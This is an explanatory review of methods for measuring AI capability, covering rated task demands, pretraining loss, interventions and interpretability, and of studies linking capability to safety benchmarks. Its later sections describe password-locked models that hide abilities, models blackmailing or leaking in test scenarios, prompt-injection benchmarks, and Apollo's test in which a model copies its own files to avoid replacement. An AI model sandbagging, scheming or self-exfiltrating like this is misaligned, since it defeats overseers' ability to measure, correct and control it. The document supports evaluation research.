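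OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions per scale, with three people rating each question, and met to settle their larger disagreements. Their final ratings agreed with GPT-4o's at 0.86 on average, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good agreement. Before the meeting, the researchers had agreed with one another at 0.83.

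Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta's Llama family and DeepSeek. To find a model's ability on one scale, they plotted its success rate at each level, using only questions that made no higher demand on any other scale. They fitted an S-shaped curve and took the level where success was 50% as the model's ability. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of each level-5 question would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3, because its success rate at each level would be the same.

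The profiles were more informative than a ranking. Bigger models mostly had more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length did better at logic, quantities, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. The result for understanding other minds is less certain, because it rests on only about 300 questions.

Ability estimates near the top of the scale are also uncertain. The highest difficulty level is "5 or above", and the best models still answered many questions at that level correctly. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues added an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero and gave it half the total weight. Any estimate above 5 therefore depends heavily on that assumption.

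If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and it fails a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, Zhou and colleagues would attribute the failure to the second scale, the only one where the demand exceeds the model's ability. This implies that the model would have done better if it had more of that ability or if the question demanded less of it. The ratings can also reveal a misleading label. One benchmark made from civil service examinations is presented as a test of logical reasoning, but its questions also make considerable demands on most of the other scales, so a low score needn't mean weak logic.

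To test whether the ratings could predict results, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model. It used a question's 18 ratings and its guessability to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They compared it with a predictor that used numerical summaries of the question's words and with a Llama model that they had trained on the full text of the questions. The figures below are averages that give more weight to more accurate models. Each is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5:

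| What the predictor had to predict | Demand ratings | Word summaries | Trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

Predictions based on the ratings were no better than the trained Llama model's on familiar tasks, but they were better on unfamiliar ones. Their probabilities were also more accurate. On unfamiliar benchmarks they were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for the alternatives. This is good evidence that the scales measure something that makes questions hard in general, not just quirks of particular benchmarks.

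The predictors' accuracy is weaker evidence for the ability levels, because the predictors used the ratings directly, not the 50% points. Some of that accuracy also came from length, unfamiliarity and guessability, which Zhou and colleagues say account for an important part of what makes success predictable. A predictor could do fairly well by learning that models fail long, open-ended questions, without learning anything about logic or social understanding.

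The ADeLe Team argues that rated scales can also reveal abilities that statistical analysis of a group of models would miss. If all the models have an ability, or all lack it, they don't differ on it, so the analysis finds no factor for it. With rated tasks, an evaluator can test a single model and still find where it fails. The team also points out that its length scale estimates what METR measures with real people, and that a single dimension explains and predicts less than many. The team is promoting its own system, but the ten easy additions support it on this last point.

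### Bands for propensities

In these models, more capability never makes a task harder, but a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A very cautious system would take the $10 and a reckless one would gamble on the $500, so only systems with a moderate attitude to risk would choose correctly.

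They therefore rate each question with a band that has a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. A system with propensity θ succeeds with probability

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

The first curve falls when the system has too little of the propensity, and the second falls when it has too much. The value a sets how sharply success falls at the edges, and A makes the probability reach 1 in the middle of the band. If the upper limit is infinite, the second curve has no effect and the formula becomes an ordinary capability model.

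GPT-4.1 rated the bands using written scales from −3 to +3 for four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, being outgoing, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prompted 12 models towards the extremes, the correlation between the strength of the prompt and the measured propensity was usually 0.9 or more, though on the outgoing scale it was only 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.12 for another model. This is a useful check because the researchers chose the strength of the prompt before they measured its effect. A low correlation is harder to interpret, since the prompt may not have changed the model's behaviour, or the scale may not have detected a real change.

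The gains in prediction were small. On questions where a model had to recognize that it lacked the information to answer, adding propensity ratings to the 18 ADeLe ratings typically raised the predictor's score by 0.02 or 0.03. On six ordinary benchmarks, which weren't designed around a propensity, the added ratings made almost no difference when the predictor was already familiar with the benchmark. When it wasn't, they raised the score by 0.019 on average and helped with 10 of the 12 models, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). Propensities seem to matter a little on such tests, but other factors account for most of the predictable variation.

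### What one system's answers cannot settle

Even with ratings fixed in advance, a single system's results don't determine everything that an evaluator might want to know about its capability. Prunty and colleagues ran into this problem when they built capability profiles of six AI systems, to compare with what 410 employees said their work required. In the simplest version of their model, with one kind of demand, the logarithm of a system's odds of success is

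κ(c − λD)

where D is the rated demand, c is the system's capability, λ is how much difficulty each level adds and κ is how heavily this capability weighs on success.

Suppose a system's measured log-odds of success at level D are 6 − 2D, so it succeeds 88% of the time at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 12% at level 4. One explanation is that the system has a capability of 6, each level adds 2 units of difficulty, and the weight is 1. Another is that it has a capability of 3, each level adds 1 unit, and the weight is 2. Both give the same chance of success on every question, so asking more questions can't show which is right.

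Both explanations agree that the system starts to fail more often than it succeeds at level 3. The data support reporting that level, but the numbers 6 and 3 depend on a choice that the data can't settle. Prunty and colleagues set κ and λ to 1, and note that both could be estimated using results from many systems. That would bring back some of the dependence on other test-takers that Voudouris and colleagues complained about, though perhaps only a little, since the demand ratings would stay fixed.

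Tasks that need several capabilities at once make the problem worse. If every question that needs a good memory also needs careful planning, it's impossible to tell from a failure which was missing. Prunty and colleagues began with 18 capabilities, dropped two because the raters disagreed too much about them, and merged the rest into eight because their demands tended to rise and fall together.

The evaluator also has to decide how capabilities combine. Good planning may make up for a poor memory, but excellent spatial reasoning won't help someone drive a car if they have never learned to work the pedals. Prunty and colleagues used a formula that can be set anywhere from averaging the capabilities to using only the weakest, and chose the setting by checking whether the method could recover the known capabilities of simulated agents. This shows that the method works if real systems combine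 capabilities as the simulated agents did.

Poor coverage is easier to fix. All of the questions needed some language ability, but 97% needed only level 1 or 2, and none reached level 5 on any of the eight merged scales. We can learn little from such questions about the upper limit of a strong model's language ability. Prunty and colleagues therefore report a range of plausible values, which harder questions would narrow.

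### Whether the circle comes back

Rating tasks before testing makes their difficulty independent of AI performance, but researchers still derive a model's capability level from its performance. Llama's ability score of 4.3 in the natural sciences can help explain why it failed a particular level-5 question, or how it performs on new questions, but not the success curve that researchers used to calculate the score. Researchers could also use the score as an independent measure to help explain something else, such as whether a model deceives its users, provided the test questions don't themselves measure deception.

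Using a language model as the rater could bring back some of the circularity. GPT-4o reasoned step by step before rating each question, and might have started to solve it. If it then gave high ratings to the questions it had trouble solving, the scales would partly measure what language models fail at. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

Prunty and colleagues reply that the rater only applies a rubric, which contains human judgements about difficulty. The agreement between GPT-4o and the human raters supports them. If GPT-4o had been rating how hard the tasks were for itself, it should have disagreed with people wherever people and models find different things hard. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the ratings predicted GPT-4o's answers better than any other model's, which could be a sign of bias. But on familiar tasks, the two predictors that used no ratings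 also did best on GPT-4o, so its answers were probably just easier to predict.

A bias that all language models share would be harder to detect. Prunty and colleagues averaged ratings from GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which reduces the effect of either model's quirks but not of mistakes they share. The two models also ranked the questions quite differently on some of the scales the researchers kept, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.81. For important claims, it would be worth having people rate a larger sample without seeing any model's answers, or using demands that a simple program can count.

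Evaluators can also make the measurement circular again by revising their scales. Suppose they raise a question's difficulty rating whenever a strong model fails it. After enough revisions, the ratings will match the failures, and "it failed because the question was hard" will explain nothing. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by revising their rubrics only during trials with human and AI raters, before they tested the 15 models. Prunty and colleagues dropped and merged scales based on patterns in the ratings, without using the systems' scores.

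The risk is greater if evaluators select the dimensions that matter most for a particular model and set of tasks, as the ADeLe Team suggests. They could not then cite that model's successes on those tasks as support for the scales. Evaluators should still be free to revise the scales, since nobody yet knows what makes tasks hard for language models and the first guesses will often be wrong. They can learn from a model's failures as long as they test the revised scale on new tasks, rated before any system attempts them.

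## Evidence from training, interventions and internal mechanisms

Even when researchers rate tasks in advance, they work out a model's ability by counting its successes. They can instead measure something else, such as how much computation was used to train the model, how well it predicts text, or what happens inside it while it works. None of these is a measure of capability until researchers show that it correlates with success at tasks. If they show this using the same scores they are trying to explain, the explanation is circular again.

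### Compute, size and design

Developers know how many parameters a model has, and how much computation they spent on training it, before anyone asks it a question. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the standard formula that links a model's size and training data to its loss, which is its average error in predicting text:

L = E + A/Pᵃ + B/Dᵇ

P is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. Researchers estimate the other values by training many models. Loss falls as P or D grows, but never below E. Training computation is roughly proportional to P × D, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much computation as a large model trained on little. The formula will usually give different losses for the two models.

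The estimates apply to one way of building and training models, and only if the developers choose good training settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and found that trying 16 settings at each size was too few to estimate the formula reliably. They needed 256 for an accurate estimate. A model can therefore perform worse than its size suggests if its developers chose poor settings.

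Comparing models from different years is harder still. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They found that, for a fixed amount of computation, the improvement in data over the period helped as much as using 12 times the computation, and the improvement in recipes as much as using 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, a model built with the 2025 data and recipe does as well as one built with the 2019 data and recipe using about 44 times as much computation.

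These models had learned from different text, so Patel and Han couldn't compare them by loss and used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. Converting 2025 computation into its 2019 equivalent with their rates therefore relies on benchmark scores. The converted figure could still help explain how well a model writes proofs, but it can't explain why the 2025 models did better on those ten benchmarks.

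Sometimes a model's design alone shows that it can't do something. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a limit from information theory to language models that compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. A memory of 64 numbers of 16 bits each holds at most 1,024 bits. A list of 1,000 random 8-bit values contains 8,000 bits, so a model with that memory can't recall the whole list, however its developers train it. In one of the paper's experiments, a small model with a 64-number memory got 99.4% of exact-recall questions wrong. Adding one layer that could look back over the whole text eliminated the errors.

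This kind of explanation is among the least circular in the field because the limit follows from the model's design. However, it explains only failures, and few everyday tasks require so much exact recall. A model that can write notes to itself may also avoid the limit.

### How well a model predicts text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" and loss are the same number.

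Loss is itself behaviour, but it usually differs from the behaviour that researchers want to explain. For example, predicting the next word of a web page is very different from proving a theorem. The two behaviours are much more similar when researchers use loss on computer code to explain how well a model writes code.

Among models trained on the same text, loss predicts capability very well. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models with equal loss had equal capabilities even when they differed in size and architecture, as long as the pretraining data was the same. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports that models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data, fall on a single curve relating loss to test performance. On some tests, such as school mathematics problems, small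 models do little better than chance, so the researchers instead measured how well the models predicted the correct answer. That measure is itself a loss, so it isn't very surprising that loss predicts it. On five easier tests they used ordinary accuracy and still found a single curve.

Researchers have to estimate such curves from test scores. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) uses the formula

score = a·e^(−L) + b

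and reports R² values between 0.843 and 0.996 on six tasks. Suppose that models with losses of 2.0 and 1.5 score 30% and 45% on some test. Those results determine a and b, and the formula then predicts about 70% for a model with a loss of 1.0. If the third model does score 70%, its low loss helps explain why, because its own score played no part in the calculation.

*SuperValid* (2026) instead uses an S-shaped curve with a floor for guessing, but also fits it to benchmark scores. So although loss measures a model independently of benchmarks, converting loss to capability generally depends on them. This doesn't make the measurement circular as long as the curve is fitted to other models' scores.

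Earlier research, as summarized in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), found that loss predicts average scores well but scores on individual tasks much less reliably. A model's score on a task can even get worse as its loss falls, if the task's data differ from its training data. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports cases in which the model with the lower pretraining loss did worse after further training.

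### The dispute over OpenAI's figures

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed loss as a common measure for AI developers (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor, so developers should track the quality of the predictor.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from 37% to 47% between GPT-3.5 and the model that did the mathematics.

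The loss of 0.76 doesn't explain the mathematics very well, because Pachocki could link the two only after a model had produced the mathematics. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki also expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. That is a real prediction, but nobody could say it had failed without first defining "transformative".

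OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, and Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This doesn't mean capability is rising seven times as fast. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares loss to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but not linearly.

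Researchers also disagree about what caused the acceleration. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the default explanation should be that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. That seems plausible, and it would mean that the change in slope reflects one company's history rather than AI in general.

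The most serious objection to measuring capability by loss is that loss misses everything developers do after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length. The two models had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. If those scores use the Epoch Capabilities Index scale, as seems likely, the gap is larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

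Much of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures in reply to Pachocki. Kaplan says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

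At the end of November 2026, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how fast the relationship between loss and capability is shifting. Ivanov predicted the Epoch index scores of 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their loss and release date. At the same loss, scores rose 6.9 points per year of release date, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. A conversion from loss to capability that was right in 2025 would therefore underestimate capability by several points a year later.

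Ivanov also checked whether measuring loss only on code, as OpenAI did, affected the result, since recent models have seen more code in training. Losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated, and the choice among them barely changed the result.

Comparing loss between companies' models is also difficult because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, while another treats it as a single token and gives it a probability of one quarter. They have predicted the word equally well, but their losses per token are 0.69 and 1.39. Ivanov adjusted for the way each model splits text. No correction would deal with Ivanov's own counterexample, a model that never writes the letter Z, because its perplexity would be infinite however capable it was.

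### Supplying the missing steps

Computation and loss describe a whole model, so they can't show why it failed at a particular task. Jo and Wilson had this problem with a model's bad film recommendations, which one theory of capability explained by weak social reasoning and another by poor knowledge of the world. Researchers could test these explanations by giving the model the relevant knowledge and checking whether its recommendations improve.

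Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, did this systematically for models that take images and video as well as text. A model that puts scenes from several cameras in the wrong order may be bad at reasoning about time, or it may have misjudged where one of the cameras was. Hu and colleagues divided ten such tasks into 46 smaller ones, and mapped which of these depended on which. They then gave models the correct answers to a task's prerequisites, incorrect answers, or no answers, and defined capability as

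Cap(X; a) = P(the model solves X | do(prerequisites of X = a))

The "do" means that the researchers set the prerequisites themselves and didn't just observe how the model handled them. With no answers supplied, the formula gives natural capability. With correct answers it gives intrinsic capability, and with incorrect ones resilience capability. These are the averages for 12 models:

| Kind of task | Natural capability | Intrinsic capability | Share of errors removed |
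|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | 51% |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | 25% |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | 28% |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 | 54% |

When given correct prerequisites, the models did better on the cognitive tasks than on the spatial and temporal ones, although high-level reasoning looks like their weakest area in the first column of figures. The four strongest models also became almost equal on cognitive tasks, scoring between 0.80 and 0.83, so most of the difference between them came from earlier steps.

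Usually one prerequisite mattered much more than the rest. In one task, supplying the answer to a single prerequisite raised accuracy from 0.27 to 0.65, which removed 52% of the failures. Across tasks, supplying only the most useful prerequisite gave 84% of the gain from supplying them all. The most useful prerequisite was rarely the one that models found hardest, so a researcher who tested each one separately and attributed the failures to the weakest would often have been wrong.

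The incorrect answers made all 12 models worse at perception and spatial tasks but made 10 of the 12 better at cognitive tasks. Perhaps even a wrong intermediate answer shows a model how to break the problem down. In long chains of planned actions, wrong answers eventually helped about as much as right ones. Some of the improvement in the last row of the table therefore probably didn't come from correcting the model's earlier mistakes, and 54% is too high an estimate of the share of cognitive failures those mistakes caused.

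Differences in presentation also confound the comparison between correct and incorrect answers. Hu and colleagues gave incorrect answers only in words, but when a correct answer concerned a place in the image, they also drew it on the image.

Intrinsic capability is still a success rate, so it can't explain why a model succeeds when it has the correct prerequisites. It can help explain why the same model fails without them, and researchers don't have to calibrate it against a benchmark to use it this way. But the explanation depends on their map of the task. If they leave out a prerequisite, failures at that step will look like an intrinsic weakness.

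### Abilities that researchers build in

In all these studies, nobody knows for certain what the models can do, so researchers can't check a measure against a known answer. They can create a known answer by hiding an ability on purpose. For example, they can train a strong model to answer like a much weaker one unless the prompt contains a password. They know the ability is there because they hid it themselves and can see the model succeed when given the password. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the model would succeed if it tried.

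Other researchers, who don't have the password, can then test elicitation methods, which use prompts, tools or further training to get the best performance out of a model. Better prompts often fail to recover the hidden ability, but training on a few good answers often recovers most of it. A low score after careful prompting is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, while a low score after further training is considerably stronger evidence.

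Further training can also teach a model something it couldn't do before. A sensible check is to train a model that never had the ability on the same few examples. If that model stays weak, the examples were probably too few to teach the skill, and the locked model must have had it already.

It isn't clear how far these results carry over to ordinary models. A lock that researchers add with brief training may be easier to break than whatever stops an ordinary model from using what it has learned. Failing to open these locks shows that a method is unreliable, but a method that opens them all might still miss an ability that researchers didn't plant.

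### Learning from correct answers

Models that answer the same questions correctly may do so in very different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tests whether these differences show how the models would do on harder questions. It covers science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

The researchers divided models by the half-year of their release. If the three best models from one half-year all answered a question correctly, they counted it as saturated, meaning too easy to separate good models. They then took newer models' correct answers to these easy questions, with all the working, and had an AI judge compare them in pairs with older models' answers. Since they already had ability scores for the older models, they could turn the judge's comparisons into predicted scores for the newer ones. They checked the predictions against ability estimates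 from harder questions, which the judge never saw. The table gives average squared errors for 16 newer models:

| Subject | Predicting the older models' average | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |

Overall, the judge's error was about a fifth of the simple prediction's, although the advantage was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. The simple prediction is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than old ones. A fairer baseline would have added the usual half-year's progress. But the judge also did better than methods based on features such as answer length, so it was probably responding to more than the style of newer models.

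The model's reasoning was often the most informative part. Removing it tripled or quadrupled the judge's error in science, coding and cybersecurity. Removing the record of the model's tool use quadrupled the error in cybersecurity but made no difference in coding.

This method largely avoids circularity. The judge compares only correct answers, so it can't count successes. A new model's results on hard questions also play no part in the prediction. But the conversion from comparisons to ability is based on older models, and it can go out of date just as the conversion from loss can.

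That happened in early 2025, when the first reasoning models in the study appeared. In mathematics, the judge's average squared error was 0.24 for the three ordinary models released in that period and 6.20 for the five reasoning models, all of which it underestimated. A squared error of 6.20 corresponds to about 2.5 units of ability. In the simplest form of item response theory, this means that a model predicted to get half of a set of questions right would actually have got about 92% right. Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge only halved the error. Anyone using such a method to decide whether a new model is dangerous would have been badly misled when reasoning models arrived.

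### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of AI models, might provide more direct evidence. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network learning to add numbers "modulo 113", which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got those sums right but failed on the other pairs, so it had evidently memorized its training examples. Much later in training, it quite suddenly began to get the other pairs right too, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking".

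Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network did its sums. It represented each number as an angle on several circles and added numbers by combining their angles, using the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

They then measured how well the network would have done at earlier stages of training using only the parts of its output that came from this method. That measure began to improve while the network was still failing on new pairs, because the mechanism was growing gradually and memorized answers were hiding it.

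Halfway through training, the network's test score would have suggested that it could not add, while the internal measure would have suggested that it was learning to. Saying that the network later succeeded because this mechanism had formed is a good causal explanation, and more informative than saying that it became good at addition. But the researchers knew what to look for only because they had analyzed the internals of a network that could already add. To predict success, they would have to recognize the mechanism in a new network before that network passed the test. Modular addition is also far simpler than the tasks people use language models for.

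Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in full-sized language models. They looked for a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a capability. They gave the same prompts to two versions of a model, one of which had further training and was better at mathematics, and averaged the difference in activity between them. They then translated this difference into the internal space of another model and added it to that model's activity as it worked.

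Researchers took a direction from a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and added it to a 14-billion-parameter model that had only been through pretraining. The larger model's score on a mathematics test rose from 61.1% to 71.3% without any change to its parameters, exceeding the 67.8% scored by the version that had received further training. The larger model must already have had most of what it needed for the higher score, so its original score understated what it could do.

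Balasubramanian and colleagues define a capability as a measurable behaviour and use the two words interchangeably. On that definition, the capability can't explain the behaviour, but the direction can, because it is a property of the model's activity and adding it changes the score. They did use behaviour for calibration, choosing the pair of source models because one was better at the task and choosing the strength of the intervention by trying many settings on a separate set of questions. It is also unclear whether the direction has much to do with mathematics. It may just make models work through problems more carefully, which would help on many kinds of test.

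Some internal measures hardly track capability. One is how closely a model's internal representations resemble those of the best models. Many researchers have noticed that larger models tend to represent the world in increasingly similar ways, but in small experiments Chen and colleagues found that similarity rose with size while success depended on the kind of memory the models had. They also cite Usama and Chang, who found that models' internal representations were more alike on problems that the models all failed (0.897, where 1 means identical) than on problems that they solved (0.830).

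## Studies that link capability to safety-relevant behaviour

Safety researchers often report that more capable models show more of certain behaviours, such as flattering users or deceiving their testers. Such a claim compares a measure of capability with a measure of behaviour. If both measures use the same answers or depend on the same skill, the claim is at least partly circular. If the measures are separate, the claim may be informative, but models that differ in capability usually differ in other ways too, and any of those could produce the pattern.

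### Safety benchmarks that behave like capability benchmarks

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything besides capability. Their paper is titled *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

To measure capability, the researchers collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, which covered subjects such as common sense, medicine and school mathematics. They put the benchmarks on the same scale and used each model's score on the first principal component, which accounted for about 71% of the variance, as its capabilities score. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, for example, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark, counting higher safety scores as safer. This correlation is 1 if both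 scores put the models in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. They repeated the comparison using training computation instead of the capabilities score for the 21 models where they could estimate it.

| Safety benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capabilities score | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 0.89 | 0.92 |
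| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to get around safety training | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
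| WMDP (biology) | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 | −0.91 |

None of these benchmarks was among the 12 in the capabilities score, so no test appears on both sides of a comparison. But TruthfulQA and ETHICS correlated with that score at around 0.8, which is what we would expect from another capability benchmark. The 12 benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, and a thirteenth that correlated with each of them at that level would correlate with their sum at about 0.81.

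The content of some tests explains why. Researchers had used QuALITY to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but it tests a model's reading comprehension. WMDP is an exam on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which Ren and colleagues scored in reverse, so a model that knows less scores higher. Its strong negative correlation with capability means that models with more general knowledge also know more about dangerous subjects. That matters for public safety, but it is little evidence of how models behave. The sycophancy result is more informative, because agreeing with a user takes no special knowledge and more capable models could easily have done it less.

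Ren and colleagues found that a common measure of calibration is strongly correlated with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Suppose one model is right on 60% of questions and always says it is 60% sure, while another is right on 90% and always says 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.24 and the more accurate one scores 0.09. Across chat models, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20.

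The correlations with training computation can't come from shared questions, but they add less evidence than they seem to, because computation and capabilities score had a rank correlation of 0.965 among models that had only been pretrained. Anything else that large models have in common, such as richer developers, would correlate with both.

Ren and colleagues treat a high correlation between a safety benchmark's scores and capability as a sign that the benchmark measures capability, but the correlation could have another cause. The company that spends the most on training may also spend the most on making its models truthful, and scores on a good test of truthfulness would then correlate with capability too. Their advice that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark should also publish its correlation with capability is sound either way.

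### A trade-off that disappeared

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four safety benchmarks for agents. R-Judge tests how well a model judges whether recorded agent actions are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in its data. AgentHarm tests how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Wang and colleagues measured capability by averaging scores on two exams: MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. They ran both exams and all four benchmarks themselves on up to 22 models.

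Two correlations that Wang and colleagues measured shrank as they tested more models. Among their first seven, models that were better at recognizing harmless records as harmless tended to complete more of AgentHarm's harmful tasks. The rank correlation between the two safety scores was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off. Once 18 models had taken both tests, the correlation was 0.02. Wang and colleagues then drew random groups of seven from the 18, and a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation between recognizing harmless records and MMLU also fell, from 0.85 among nine models to 0.16 among 20.

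The way researchers score a test also matters. R-Judge's official score rewards catching unsafe records and gives no direct credit for marking harmless ones as safe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results. Models' official scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their MMLU scores. Depending on the scoring method, someone could therefore use the same answers to report that recognizing risk depends heavily on capability or hardly at all.

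If a single underlying property called safety produced all these scores, the benchmarks should rank models in similar orders, but the median correlation between them was only 0.22. Llama-3.1-8B came first of the 18 models on AgentHarm and last at recognizing harmless records. In a principal component analysis of three safety scores and the two exams, the first component explained 49% of the variance, but a sample of 18 models can easily produce a large component by chance. Wang and colleagues used a standard check that keeps a component only if it is larger than those found in random data, and no component passed in the rank-based version of the analysis. Leaving out Meta's models also reversed the direction in which AgentHarm counted in the analysis.

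Wang and colleagues therefore make no claim about a hidden safety factor, and 18 models are too few to rule one out. The component would have been a poor candidate anyway, because both exams weighed heavily in it. A "safety" score based on it would largely have measured knowledge.

They also compared exam scores with behaviour in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, those with more knowledge tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between exam scores and good behaviour. The correlation was −0.16 after adding 19 newer models, and 0.07 among the newer models alone. These estimates are uncertain enough that the relationship may not have changed. But a researcher who tested only the first 21 models could have concluded that knowledge makes models more dangerous, a pattern that did not appear among the newer ones.

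### When misbehaving takes skill

AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B got the best score although it was among the weakest models on GPQA, and the score alone doesn't show whether it refused the harmful tasks or tried and failed. Weak models don't always score well, since Mistral-Nemo did even worse on GPQA and completed far more of the harmful work. Still, any test scored this way tends to make capable models look less safe, because they complete more of what they attempt.

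The same problem affects a well-known finding about scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. In June 2025, *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming*, from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported higher average rates of scheming in more capable models. Apollo took one older model from each of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as a baseline, and compared each company's newer models with that company's baseline. It did not use a capability score, so "more capable" roughly meant "newer, from the same company".

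The circularity comes from the tests, not from this way of ranking models, which doesn't use their scheming. In one test, the model has to discover that another model will replace it, work out that copying its own files to a different server would prevent this, and type the right commands. A model that can't do all this will score zero however willing it is. The scheming rate therefore depends partly on the capability that the title gives as its explanation. It also depends on willingness, because a model could see the opportunity and decline to take it.

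Apollo Research hoped to separate capability from propensity in its scheming tests by telling models that nothing mattered except their goal. This prompt was meant to override a model's own inclinations so that only its ability would affect the result, but Apollo later concluded that it hadn't worked. A model that schemes in 70% of runs may just be more willing to scheme than one that schemes in 30%, rather than better at it. A rate above zero does show that the model is capable of simple scheming. Apollo has since largely stopped trying to distinguish capability from propensity in these tests.

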